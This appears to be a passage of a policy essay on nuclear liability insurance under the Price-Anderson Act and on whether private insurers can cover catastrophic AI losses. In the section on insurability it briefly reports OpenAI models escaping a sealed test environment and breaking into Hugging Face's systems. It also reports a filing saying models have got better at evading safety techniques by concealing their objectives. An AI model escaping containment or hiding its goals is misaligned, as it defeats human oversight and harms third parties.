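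Suppose accidents that exceed the cap cause an average of $100 billion in damage above it. If the odds of such an accident are one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year), the subsidy is $100,000 per reactor-year. At one in 100,000 it is $1 million, and at one in 10,000 it is $10 million. For the 94 reactors operating in the United States, the total would be between $9.4 million and $940 million a year. Accidents this large are too rare for experience to show which of these odds is right.

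The evidence in Duke Power shows how sensitive the subsidy estimate is to its assumptions. In Kendall's summary of the Reactor Safety Study, an average meltdown would cause $400 million of property damage and 400 deaths from cancer in later years, and the chance of one was 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. The property damage alone is below the $560 million cap at the time. If each death counts as a $1 million loss, the total is $800 million, which exceeds the cap by $240 million. Multiplying that excess by the chance of a meltdown gives a subsidy of $12,000 per reactor-year.

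The study's worst case was far more destructive, with $14 billion of property damage and about 48,000 deaths, but its odds were one in a billion, so it adds only about $60 to the subsidy. A full calculation would also include the accidents in between. The odds of a moderately bad accident can matter much more than the size of the worst case, which gets most of the attention in arguments about nuclear liability.

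Most of those inputs were disputed. If meltdowns were ten times as likely, as Kendall believed, the $12,000 would become $120,000. The Environmental Protection Agency reviewed the study and concluded that it had understated the risk by a factor of between one and several hundred, which would raise the top of the range to a few million dollars. The U.S. Supreme Court described the study's 1-in-20,000 accident as causing less than $100 million of property damage and only minor health effects. Such an accident would not have reached the cap, so it would have added nothing to the subsidy.

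### The published estimates

In 1990, the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell tried to avoid the disagreement by using market prices. They used the premiums insurers charged for the layer they did cover to infer how likely the insurers thought various losses were, then extrapolated to losses that nobody would insure. They estimated the subsidy at about $22 million per reactor-year under the rules Congress adopted in 1988. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million per reactor-year, or $237 million a year for the whole industry.

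In *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008), the Congressional Budget Office used studies by the NRC and the Department of Energy to estimate the subsidy at about $600,000 per reactor-year, less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new nuclear plant.

To compare these sums with the cost of electricity, take a 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time. It generates about 7.9 million megawatt-hours a year.

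| Estimate | Starting point | Subsidy per reactor-year | Subsidy per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell | Insurance premiums | $22 million | $2.80 |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | Dubin and Rothwell's method, reworked | $2.3 million | $0.29 |
| Congressional Budget Office | Government studies | $0.6 million | $0.08 |

(The estimates are in the dollars of different years, so the comparison is rough.)

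The highest estimate is about 37 times the lowest. But nuclear electricity costs tens of dollars per megawatt-hour, so even the highest, $2.80, would be a few per cent of the total, and the other two would be well under 1%. I would not put much weight on any one estimate, but together they suggest that the expected cost of accidents above the cap is not a large part of the cost of nuclear power.

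The Congressional Budget Office defines the subsidy slightly differently, as the extra premium an operator would pay for full cover instead of cover up to the cap. This matters because insurers charge for tying up capital as well as for expected claims, as the nuclear pools did in the 1950s. Suppose investors set aside $100 billion to cover one accident at any of the 94 reactors, and asked for 1% a year in return. The operators would pay $1 billion a year, or $10.6 million per reactor, even if the expected loss were only $100,000 per reactor. Insurance above the cap, if anyone sold it, could therefore cost many times the expected loss.

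### Does the cap hide the cost of nuclear power?

Critics of the Act think these small numbers understate how much the subsidy matters. Taxpayers for Common Sense (2021), a budget watchdog, calls the Act a major subsidy that supports all civilian nuclear power. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Nuclear Power as Taxpayer Patronage* ranks the cap, along with the government's responsibility for nuclear waste, among the subsidies that matter most to the industry's survival. It adds that the industry was supposed to need such help for only five or ten years. On this view, the price of nuclear electricity leaves out its worst risk, so investors and customers favor it too much over other sources of power.

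Critics can also cite the Union of Concerned Scientists' observation that plant owners can get far more insurance for damage to their own sites and for lost business than the industry says is the maximum available for harm to outsiders. The minimum on-site coverage, $1.06 billion, is about twice the primary layer of coverage for harm to outsiders.

But if the subsidy is worth only $600,000 a year, companies had little reason to threaten to leave the business without it. The same fear of ruin that held utilities back in 1956 probably explains the threats. Fred R. Rippy, Inc., one of the firms that wrote to Congress in 1975, made what its president called "very minute parts" for nuclear plants. A firm like that could lose everything over a small contract. It needed protection from being sued, which channelling claims to the operator could have provided without capping what the operator owed.

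Supporters reply that bankruptcy would limit what operators paid anyway. Suppose the operator in the $30 billion accident still has $10 billion after losing its plant. Without the cap, victims could collect that $10 billion, which would reduce the shortfall from $13.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The operator's limited assets account for the remaining $3.7 billion. The reply was stronger in 1978, when Duke would have run out of money before it reached the cap. Today its strength depends on how much the operator owns and whether it holds its reactors in a subsidiary with few other assets.

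Supporters also argue that victims get their money sooner and with more certainty than they would from ordinary lawsuits. The Act allows insurers and the government to make emergency payments straight away, without asking victims to sign away their claims. In ordinary lawsuits, with no orderly way to divide the money, the first people to win could empty the company's accounts before others had fallen ill. Most of these advantages come from the guaranteed money and the single court, and Congress could keep both without a cap.

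A further reply, true for commercial reactors, is that the government has made money on the arrangement. Operators have paid fees for their federal indemnities, and no accident has ever produced claims above the primary layer. But the fees were low. At the full statutory rate, a reactor producing 3,000 megawatts of heat would pay $90,000 a year for $500 million of cover. That is 0.018% of the sum insured, about a thirtieth of the rate in the private pools' highest quote in the 1950s. Some discount was reasonable, because the government would pay only after the private insurance ran out. The gain on commercial reactors also leaves out the roughly $65 million that the Department of Energy had paid by 2000 in claims involving its own nuclear operations.

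A record with no accidents above the cap is also weak evidence of how likely they are. If the chance of one is 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, a fleet of 100 reactors has a 95% chance of getting through 50 years without any. Even at 1 in 10,000, it has a 61% chance. The government could easily have collected more than it paid out while charging far too little for the risk.

### Fukushima and unlimited liability

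A tsunami struck Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, and three of its reactors melted down. Japan had no liability cap, so the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), was liable for all the damage. The Congressional Research Service, citing press reports, says damages to the public have exceeded $90 billion.

TEPCO could not have raised that much by itself. The Japanese government set up a public body to finance the compensation with the help of government bonds, and TEPCO and the other nuclear utilities are supposed to repay the money over time. In 2012 the government also took a controlling stake in TEPCO. Even though TEPCO's liability was unlimited, the state had to step in to keep the payments going, which bears out the supporters' point about bankruptcy.

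The cap can still make a difference. If three reactors at one American site caused $90 billion of damage, the $47.8 billion limit for three separate accidents would leave $42.2 billion unpaid. But the Act defines a nuclear incident as "any occurrence" that causes nuclear damage, so if one tsunami damaged all three reactors, a court might treat the damage as a single incident. The limit would then be $16.3 billion, leaving $73.7 billion unpaid.

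TEPCO remained liable for the whole sum while the government advanced the cash. An American operator's liability would end at the cap. After the accident, Congress would have to decide how much of the remaining damages the industry would pay, how much taxpayers would pay, and how much would go uncompensated.

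## Did the scheme pay victims and make reactors safer?

The Act's one large test came on 28 March 1979, when equipment failures, design problems and operators' mistakes led to a partial meltdown at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The insurers paid people quickly. But very little radiation escaped, so the accident tested how the scheme copes with an evacuation, not with a contaminated city. It is harder to judge whether the Act also made reactors safer, because so much else changed after 1979.

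### Three Mile Island

The governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area within five miles of the plant. The insurers opened a claims office within 24 hours, according to Arceneaux and colleagues, and advanced families money for food, lodging and transport. The insurers asked people to return any unspent money, and the NRC says people returned several thousand dollars. The insurers also paid more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages.

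The insurers settled a class action over residents' economic losses from the Three Mile Island accident, but other litigation continued until 2003, 24 years after the accident.

The insurers paid about $71 million in all. The Congressional Research Service describes the whole sum as damage payments, but Arceneaux and colleagues count only $42 million as compensation and the other $29 million as expenses. The total was about half the $140 million of private insurance then available, so the other operators never owed a retrospective premium.

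Claimants got 59 cents of each dollar, which is high for nuclear claims. Between 1957 and 2018, the insurers handled 243 alleged incidents and spent about $522 million, of which $371 million went to expenses. Ten class actions accounted for nearly $291 million of that. The insurers spent almost $15 on expenses for every dollar they paid in compensation, excluding Three Mile Island and one other large settlement.

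American Nuclear Insurers says that most of the class actions had no basis in law and that only the courts could show this. That may well be true, although the insurers were paying for the defence. The ratio of legal costs to compensation would matter a great deal after a bad accident, because both come out of the same limited money.

### Why the accident was not "extraordinary"

The NRC's waivers of legal defences did not help the people around Three Mile Island, because the NRC found in April 1980 that the accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence (NRC, 1980). Anyone who sued might therefore still have to prove that the company had been negligent.

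Radiation doses from the accident were far too low to meet the radiation test. NRC staff calculated the dose for a hypothetical person who kept moving to wherever the radiation outside the plant was worst, and even that dose was at most a quarter of what the test required. The most exposed real person probably received about 75 millirem. The threshold for a whole-body dose was 20 rem, roughly 270 times as much.

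The NRC therefore did not need to decide whether the accident met the separate test of offsite damage. It probably did, since $5 million of damage is one way to meet that test and the insurers eventually paid more than $40 million in compensation.

Congress wrote these rules in 1966 with a sudden, large release in mind. They don't suit an accident well if it drives people from their homes without contaminating them, and the commissioners admitted some reservations about the rules. The campaign group Public Citizen had already petitioned for looser criteria on behalf of five residents of nearby Middletown. In 1985 the NRC proposed three alternatives, two of which would have cut the whole-body threshold to 5 rem.

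Nothing came of them. Travers (2000), in *Withdrawal of Proposed Rule and Denial of Petition for Rulemaking*, advised the commissioners to keep the old criteria, arguing that Congress had meant the waivers only for exceptional events. The NRC rejected the petition that year, 21 years after receiving it, which Public Citizen complained about in *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary* (2000).

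In 1988 Congress fixed part of the problem by amending the Act to expressly cover the costs of a precautionary evacuation, even if no radiation escapes. But the waivers still do not apply to a family's claim for money lost in such an evacuation.

### Inspections and premiums

American Nuclear Insurers sends specialised engineers to inspect the sites it insures and gives the operators its reports and recommendations. According to Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, it uses the inspections to set an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to a site's basic premium. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the answer, though it did not fund the research.

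The rating seems to track safety. According to Trout, John Gudgel's dissertation, *Insurance as a Private Sector Regulator and Promoter of Security and Safety* (2022), found that the rating correlates with NRC reports on the plants and with a safety index from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own inspection body. *Insurance and the public–private management of risk at US commercial nuclear power* (Gudgel, 2023) also finds a relationship between premiums and key measures of safety.

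Trout's summary doesn't give the strength of the correlation or the number of reactors behind it, so it is hard to know how reliable it is. Some of the match with the NRC's reports may arise because the insurers consider a plant's regulatory record when they set its premium. The match with INPO's index is more convincing, since INPO usually keeps its scores private.

If the correlation holds up, the insurers can tell a well-run plant from a badly run one. Shavell's argument for compulsory insurance depends on that ability, but it also requires premiums high enough to change what operators do, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

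Premiums depend mostly on a reactor's size and on how many people and how much property are near it. An operator can't do much about either once it has built the plant. The insurers then lower or raise the premium based on how the plant's operating record compares with other plants'.

A 20% surcharge on the average single-reactor premium of $1.1 million would cost a badly run plant $220,000 a year. If electricity sells for $30 a megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses $720,000 in sales each day it is shut down. A year's surcharge would therefore be less than the sales lost in an eight-hour shutdown.

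The operator may not lose the whole $220,000. The insurers put about three-quarters of each premium into a reserve, hold it for ten years, and then refund what is left after the industry's claims. In 2018 they returned 70% of the premiums that operators had paid in 2008. If surcharges are refunded at the same rate, the bad plant in the example eventually gets $154,000 back. The size of the refund depends on the whole industry's claims, so an operator cannot get a bigger one just by running its own plant well.

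A refusal to insure would be a much stronger threat than a surcharge. An operator that lost its policy would have to find another way to show that it could pay $500 million, or stop running the plant.

### Did insurers judge the odds better than the government?

Trout's best evidence that insurers judged the risk well is a comparison of accident estimates. Chernick and colleagues (1981) inferred from insurance premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study, often called the Rasmussen Report, estimated once in 20,000, which is 50 times lower. A 1992 NRC review estimated the odds from actual events, and Trout reports that the insurers' figure proved more accurate.

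These figures measure different things. The Rasmussen figure came from an engineering model of how reactors might fail. The 1992 review used operating experience to estimate the chance of damage to a reactor's core. The insurers' figure is inferred from a price, which includes much more than the expected cost of claims.

The 2025 premium of $1.1 million shows how hard it is to infer the probability of a claim from a premium. If every claim used up the full $500 million of cover and insurers charged only what they expected to pay out, the premium would imply one such claim every 455 years, which is close to the 1981 result. But if operators later get 70% of the premium back, it implies about one every 1,500 years. Allowing for expenses and profit would lower the implied frequency further, while assuming smaller claims would raise it. The same method would also have produced a probability from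 the pools' 1950s prices, even though those were closer to a charge for the use of capital.

The dates also favour the insurers, because Rasmussen's team published four years before Three Mile Island and Chernick and colleagues published two years after it. But the accident does not seem to have badly surprised the insurers. Arceneaux and colleagues say that nuclear liability prices rose only modestly afterwards, and that insurers increased the cover they offered from $140 million to $160 million.

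Whether or not one in 400 was reasonable in 1981, it is far too high for the reactors of recent decades. The United States had roughly 100 reactors running between 1998 and 2020, or about 2,200 reactor-years, and none had a significant accident. At one in 400, we would expect five or six accidents, and the chance of none would be about 0.4%. The NRC now puts the probability of a core damage accident at 0.05 over ten years. If that covers the whole fleet of 94 reactors, as it seems to, the probability is about one in 19,000 per reactor-year, close to Rasmussen's original estimate.

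The insurers may have been right about the reactors of the 1970s, and reactors may since have become much safer. The operating record is consistent with this, but 2,200 reactor-years without an accident are too few to tell whether the odds of one are one in 20,000 or one in 5,000.

None of these figures is the chance of an accident that exceeds the liability cap. The Three Mile Island accident severely damaged a reactor core but led to $42 million of compensation. Using one in 400 in the subsidy formula would treat every accident that severely damages a core as a catastrophe for the public.

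Members of American Nuclear Insurers have also kept more of the risk themselves. They kept 31% of the liability under each policy in 1998 and 66% by 2019, passing the rest to reinsurers. Trout reasonably reads this as growing confidence. Yet despite six decades of mostly good experience, the most cover they would sell for one site fell from $546 million in 1957, adjusted for inflation, to $450 million in 2019.

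### INPO and the utilities' mutual

After Three Mile Island the utilities set up INPO to develop safety standards and inspect one another's plants. They gave it a budget of $11 million a year, according to Reason's *Insuring Nuclear Safety*. Its inspection teams include experienced plant operators, who know where problems are likely to be.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has no legal power to punish anyone. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's success to the involvement of every nuclear utility's top executives and to harsh but private peer reviews. A chief executive whose plant does badly has to face the other chief executives, all of whom would suffer from an accident there.

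Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1996), describes a utility that ignored INPO's warnings. INPO broke with its usual secrecy and shared the warnings with the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, cites this case as evidence that the industry's self-regulation had real force.

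Insurance gives INPO much of that force. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the utilities' mutual, requires its members to join INPO. After Three Mile Island, the NRC began requiring operators to insure against the cost of stabilising and cleaning up their own sites, because it feared they might not be able to pay. NEIL is now the only company that sells this cover, so an operator must belong to INPO to keep the insurance the NRC requires.

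This is probably the clearest case of insurance affecting nuclear safety, but it comes from a separate NRC rule about damage to the operator's own plant, not from the liability cap or the insurance that Price-Anderson requires.

NEIL's members also have good reason to watch each other, because they share the cost of one another's wrecked plants. The clean-up at Three Mile Island took about 12 years and cost $973 million, 23 times what the public received in compensation.

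### What else made reactors safer?

According to Claims Journal, American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident and more than 90% of the time in the three years before 2010. These figures measure reliability, not safety, but a plant that rarely breaks down probably also has fewer chances to have an accident.

The nuclear blogger Jack Devanney gives Price-Anderson much of the credit. He says that Three Mile Island made operators realise they insured one another under the Act, an arrangement he calls a "suicide pact", and that they created INPO in response.

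This explanation is hard to believe in purely financial terms because the sums involved in 1979 were small. An operator could then owe at most $5 million per reactor for an accident elsewhere, and the claims from Three Mile Island were far too small to trigger even that payment. Congress raised the limit only years after the utilities founded INPO. The operators did depend on one another, but mainly because a second accident could have turned the public and the regulators against all of them.

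Research by Gunningham and Rees in 1997 fits this better. In Trout's summary, self-regulation worked in the nuclear industry because of peer pressure, the constant threat of government action, and a shared dependence on fragile public trust.

Operators also had commercial reasons to improve. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time instead of 60% produces an extra 2.6 million megawatt-hours a year, worth $79 million at $30 each. Even today, an operator can owe at most $24.7 million per reactor in any one year for somebody else's accident.

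The aftermath of Fukushima helps to separate the effect of regulators on safety from that of insurers. The NRC required American plants to prepare better for floods, earthquakes and the loss of power. The industry put an extra layer of backup equipment at its sites and opened two national centres, in Memphis and Phoenix, to send more in an emergency. American Nuclear Insurers followed the accident closely, and one of its member companies left. But its premiums did not change, so higher premiums cannot explain why American reactors became safer after 2011.

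Some critics think the Act made operators less careful. The economist Anthony Heyes writes that it largely removed liability for offsite damage from individual operators. Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S.* (2016) argues that pooling gives operators no reason to consider the financial cost of hazards specific to their own plant or location. This is true of retrospective premiums, which are the same for every large reactor, but the primary premium does depend on a plant's location and operating record.

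The criticism applies even more strongly to the original scheme, because the fee for the federal indemnity depended on how much heat a reactor produced. A careless operator paid the same rate as a careful one, so the fee for nearly nine-tenths of the cover gave operators no incentive to be careful.

No one can say exactly how much each of these forces contributed. Every commercial reactor in the country came under the Act, so there are no reactors outside it to compare, and INPO, NEIL and many new regulations all arrived within a few years of the Three Mile Island accident. Fear of another such accident, tighter regulation and the owners' stake in their own plants can explain most of the improvement, even if the liability rules contributed little.

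### Can insurers act as regulators?

The nuclear case is part of a wider argument about whether insurers can do some of the work of government. In *Outsourcing Regulation*, Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that insurers sometimes can. Insurers collect information about their customers' risks and decide which precautions to reward. They may do this better than a government agency, and they lose money if they judge wrongly.

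Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are more doubtful. *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) points out that close monitoring is expensive and that insurers often lack the data to price each customer's risk accurately. An insurer that pays for safety research also helps its competitors, who can copy the results for free, and an insurer that makes strict demands may lose customers to a laxer rival. Insurers have also underpriced cover to win business, or rewarded precautions that meet a checklist but do little to reduce risk.

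Trout replied in 2024 that these obstacles mostly disappear when the risk is as large and rare as a nuclear accident. No single insurer can cover such a risk, so insurers have to pool their money, and the pool has no competitors to undercut it or copy its research. Because the law requires insurance, customers can't avoid the pool's demands by going without it. The insurers also have few past accidents to learn from, so they have to study how a plant might fail, which means inspecting it.

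American Nuclear Insurers fits this description quite well. It has a monopoly, its customers must have cover, and it inspects them. This gives it the power to regulate them, but two features of the nuclear scheme weaken its incentive to do so.

The insurers' losses stop at $500 million, however much damage an accident does. Most of the operators' premiums also go into a refundable reserve, which can be used to pay claims. Operators paid about $640 million into it between 2009 and 2017, and none of that was due for refund until 2019. Before deducting claims, this was more than enough to pay out a full $450 million policy, the largest then available. After one serious accident, the operators would therefore lose much of the money they expected to get back, while the insurers might lose rather little of their own.

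This makes the private pool more like a mutual insurer than it appears, and gives operators more reason to police one another. It is weaker evidence that outside insurers, with their own capital at stake, will police the operators.

Even Abraham and Schwarcz have fewer doubts about mutuals. A mutual's owners pay for one another's accidents, understand the technology, and can't easily be fooled by a plant that looks good only on paper. For these reasons, Trout (2025) prefers a mutual for AI developers. The nuclear record partly supports this preference, because NEIL's link to INPO puts more visible pressure on operators than the surcharges on liability premiums do. But NEIL's power over operators came from an NRC rule, and INPO could threaten to take its warnings to the NRC, which could shut a plant down. Trout does not claim that insurance could replace a regulator, and nuclear insurance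 has always operated alongside one.

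## Can private insurers cover catastrophic AI losses?

Private insurers will cover some of the harm an AI developer might do to other people, probably up to a few hundred million dollars, which is about as much as they offer at a nuclear site. If a nuclear accident causes more damage than the reactor operator's insurance covers, other reactor operators help pay for it, but an AI developer would have only its own money. Most insurers are also trying to reduce the AI risk they already carry.

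### Insurers are writing AI out of ordinary policies

Most business policies in force today were written before generative AI was common, and insurers generally accept that these policies cover losses from it. The industry calls this silent cover, because the insurer never decided to offer it or charged for it. In July 2026, a report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), with co-authors from Anthropic, OpenAI and several insurers, estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent.

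Insurers are now securing the right to withdraw cover for AI losses. The best account of this is *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, has produced templates for excluding generative AI, and the one for general business liability took effect on 1 January 2026. More than 60 insurance groups, including Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG, have filed to exclude AI, and state regulators have approved over 80% of insurers' requests.

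An insurer that files an exclusion doesn't have to use it, and AIG says it has no current plans to use its own. But some of the exclusions are very broad. W. R. Berkley's removes cover for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose cover for a lawsuit because the complaint mentions AI. In July the Insurance Services Office confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

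CSIS also reproduces a table from the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, which sets 14 kinds of AI risk against eight kinds of business policy. The table marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. I think this overstates how far insurers have withdrawn, because most combinations would be excluded for any kind of risk. An employment policy, for example, isn't expected to pay for a patent dispute. Product and general liability policies still covered injuries and physical damage caused by faulty AI, which matter most in a catastrophe.

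The nuclear exclusions of 1958 freed capital for the nuclear pools, but insurers have so far excluded AI from ordinary policies without creating a pool to cover it. They also seem to be reacting mainly to ordinary lawsuits. The cumulative number of US lawsuits over generative AI grew almost elevenfold between 2021 and 2025.

### What specialist insurers offer

A few insurers sell cover designed for AI. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold a policy that pays if an AI system's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Armilla, which is backed by syndicates at Lloyd's of London, covers errors and underperformance up to $25 million per customer. AIUC offers up to $50 million to customers whose AI agents pass an audit against AIUC's safety standard. Testudo began selling cover for lawsuits over generative AI in January 2026, and CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its products in June.

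These policies are mostly for businesses that use AI, such as a company whose chatbot gives a customer the wrong price or whose hiring software discriminates. Even the largest limit, $50 million, is a tenth of the primary layer of insurance at a nuclear site.

### Cover for the developers themselves

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, can buy only a little more cover than this. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon, though Semafor notes that people disputed the figure. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said the insurance industry did not yet have enough capacity for companies that provide frontier models.

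In a 2025 article, Trout estimated from talks with insurers that a developer would pay 6 to 10% of the coverage limit each year for a policy of a few hundred million dollars. Trout also estimated that insurers would probably refuse to cover much more than $500 million. At those rates, a $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. The average single-reactor nuclear site pays 0.22% of its limit, so AI coverage would be roughly 27 to 45 times as expensive per dollar of coverage.

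If that price reflected only expected claims, as assumed earlier for the nuclear premium, it would imply one full payout every 10 to 17 years. A copyright case could use up $300 million without any catastrophe, and Anthropic has already agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion in one. Insurance did not fully pay for that settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). So even at these prices, a developer may be buying coverage that ordinary lawsuits would use up, leaving little or nothing for a disaster.

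Anthropic told investors much the same in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. It warned that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (quoted in Zeballos-Roig (2026), *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It said that a single insurer, or even "the insurance industry in the aggregate", might not have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic incident (quoted in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). Anthropic also disclosed that it has given indemnities with no upper limit.

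Companies list almost every conceivable danger in this part of a prospectus, partly to protect themselves if shareholders sue, so the warning alone would be weak evidence of what insurers have refused to sell. But it matches what Aon and Trout report from the insurers' side.

Developers also use contracts to limit what they owe. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at the amount the customer paid in the previous twelve months, except for intellectual property claims. But a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never signed those terms, and they could still sue for everything they lost.

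Another option is a captive, an insurer that a company owns and uses to insure itself. Google, Microsoft and Meta already have them for some risks, and OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered them. A captive can buy reinsurance, but the company still bears any loss that isn't reinsured. The company also lacks an outside inspector with its own money at stake, which is why Trout's proposed insurance mandate would bar captives that insure only their parent.

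### Testing AI against the insurers' criteria

Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria that the Swiss Re actuary Baruch Berliner set out in 1982. These are a longer version of the conditions that nuclear reactors fell short of in the 1950s. In 2025 the Geneva Association assessed business use of AI in general and found that generative AI failed three of the criteria and met five more only with difficulty. The risk of a catastrophe caused by one developer's model meets some of the criteria better than general business use does, and others worse.

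An insurable loss should be random, meaning that the insured should not be able to choose whether it happens. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing some models' hacking ability in a sealed environment when the models escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI did not intend this, so it was an accident in the insurance sense. But OpenAI had switched off the models' safety guardrails for the test, and an insurer would want a say in decisions like that.

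**Maximum possible loss.** AI risk fails this condition for insurability most clearly. According to *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026), the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost about $10 billion worldwide, and the faulty CrowdStrike software update of 2024 cost tens of billions. Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. Nobody knows which of these an AI catastrophe would most resemble in cost.

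**Average loss.** CSIS notes that false or fabricated AI content has cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars and the engineering firm Arup $25 million. Losses that vary widely can still be insurable. Car accidents range from scratched paint to multiple deaths, and motor insurers can cover them because they know how common each kind is.

No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so insurers have no past cases from which to estimate frequency. Researchers counted 362 AI incidents in 2025, but insurers could learn little about the chance of a huge incident from even a complete record of small ones. Trout replies that insurers can test an AI system directly and cheaply, which they could never do with a reactor meltdown. This is an advantage, but developers replace their models so often that test results soon go out of date.

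An insurer needs to know roughly as much about a risk as its customer does. CSIS considers the lack of this information the most basic problem, because insurers cannot see how thousands of businesses use AI. Getting it from a handful of developers should be easier, because an insurer could inspect them much as American Nuclear Insurers inspects reactors. But inspections cannot reveal what the developers themselves have not found out, and they may not know enough. According to Nolan, Anthropic says in its filing that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result."

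Developers can afford the premiums. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to press reports cited in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026). Even $10 billion of cover at a 10% premium would cost $1 billion a year, or about 1.5% of Anthropic's annualized revenue.

**Limits.** Nobody appears willing to sell $10 billion of cover to a developer. The shortage is on the insurers' side.

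The last two criteria, public policy and legality, concern whether society and the law accept the insurance. Insuring accidental harm to the public is normal, and US law requires it for reactors. Insurers are more uneasy about seeming to underwrite biased or harmful content, and the law on who is liable for AI harms is still changing.

### Three different problems called "uninsurable"

People call AI catastrophes uninsurable for three reasons, which need different remedies. The odds may be too uncertain to price, the loss may be too large for private capital, or the event may leave nobody to pay or collect. Anthropic touches on all three in its IPO filing. It says insurers may lack the expertise and the capacity to cover the harm, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), and elsewhere in the filing it warns of "existential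 risks to humanity".

Uncertainty about the odds of a catastrophe is the least serious of these obstacles. The nuclear pools of the 1950s sold limited cover without knowing the chance of a meltdown. Insurers could do the same for AI, and Trout's figure of 6 to 10% suggests that some would. Better testing and shared incident records should lower the price.

Size and correlation are harder to deal with. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies of $10 million each to businesses that use AI, and each has a 1% chance of a full claim in a year. The insurer expects 10 claims, costing $100 million. If the claims are independent, it will almost never see more than 20, so $200 million of capital is enough. Now suppose all 1,000 businesses run the same model, and claims can arise only from a defect that affects them all at once. The insurer then has a 1% chance each year of owing $10 billion, and otherwise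 owes nothing.

The expected cost is $100 million a year in both cases. But the price has to cover the capital too:

premium = expected claims + *r* × capital,

where *r* is the yearly return that investors want for putting their money at risk. If *r* is 5%, the independent policies cost $110,000 each and the correlated ones cost $600,000. More data would not close that gap, because the insurer in this example already knows the odds exactly.

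Kalinich likewise says insurers can't afford a single mistake by an AI provider that turns into "1,000 or 10,000 losses". A policy sold to the developer concentrates that risk in one contract. The charge for capital could be many times the expected loss, as with nuclear cover above the cap.

Private insurance cannot meaningfully cover human extinction. An insurer that promised $10 trillion in the event of extinction would never have to pay, so it could offer the policy for free. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Even if every insurer agreed with him, competition would keep that risk out of premiums, because it adds nothing to expected claims.

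An insurer can't lose more than it has, so it has little reason to charge for losses beyond the point where it would go bankrupt. Premiums are therefore least informative about the worst outcomes, and a low price for catastrophe cover would not mean that a catastrophe was unlikely.

### What happened in other lines of insurance

The insurance industry's favourite comparison is with cyber insurance, which began as a niche product in the late 1990s. Insurers later excluded digital losses from ordinary policies and sold separate cover for them, which had become mainstream by the late 2010s. Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that AI would follow the same path and that worries about insurability would prove "exaggerated or unwarranted."

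Private insurers may well be able to cover everyday AI claims, since some already do so without government help. I find the comparison with cyber insurance less reassuring for catastrophes. Cyber insurers learned to price their product from a series of costly but survivable breaches at companies such as Target and Equifax. To learn to price AI catastrophes the same way, insurers would need several to happen first.

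Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that cyber insurance did much for security even after it became profitable. As CSIS summarises their 2025 study, insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked shallow questions about security, and routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which may have helped to finance more attacks. CSIS accepts this account but thinks better standards and independent verifiers could avoid a repeat. (Its sponsor, the non-profit Fathom, developed the verification scheme the paper recommends.)

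Trout disagrees about how far the failure extends. Cyber insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously instead of using a yearly questionnaire, and they have agreed on some basic requirements, such as multi-factor authentication. Even where they can't tell a careful customer from a careless one, they charge larger companies more. Trout argues that such crude premiums would still slow the AI race a little, because they would rise as a developer did more.

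At present prices, insurance premiums are too small to affect a decision about whether to release a model. A $30 million premium is less than 0.05% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. To influence that decision, a premium would have to reflect far more cover than any insurer now sells.

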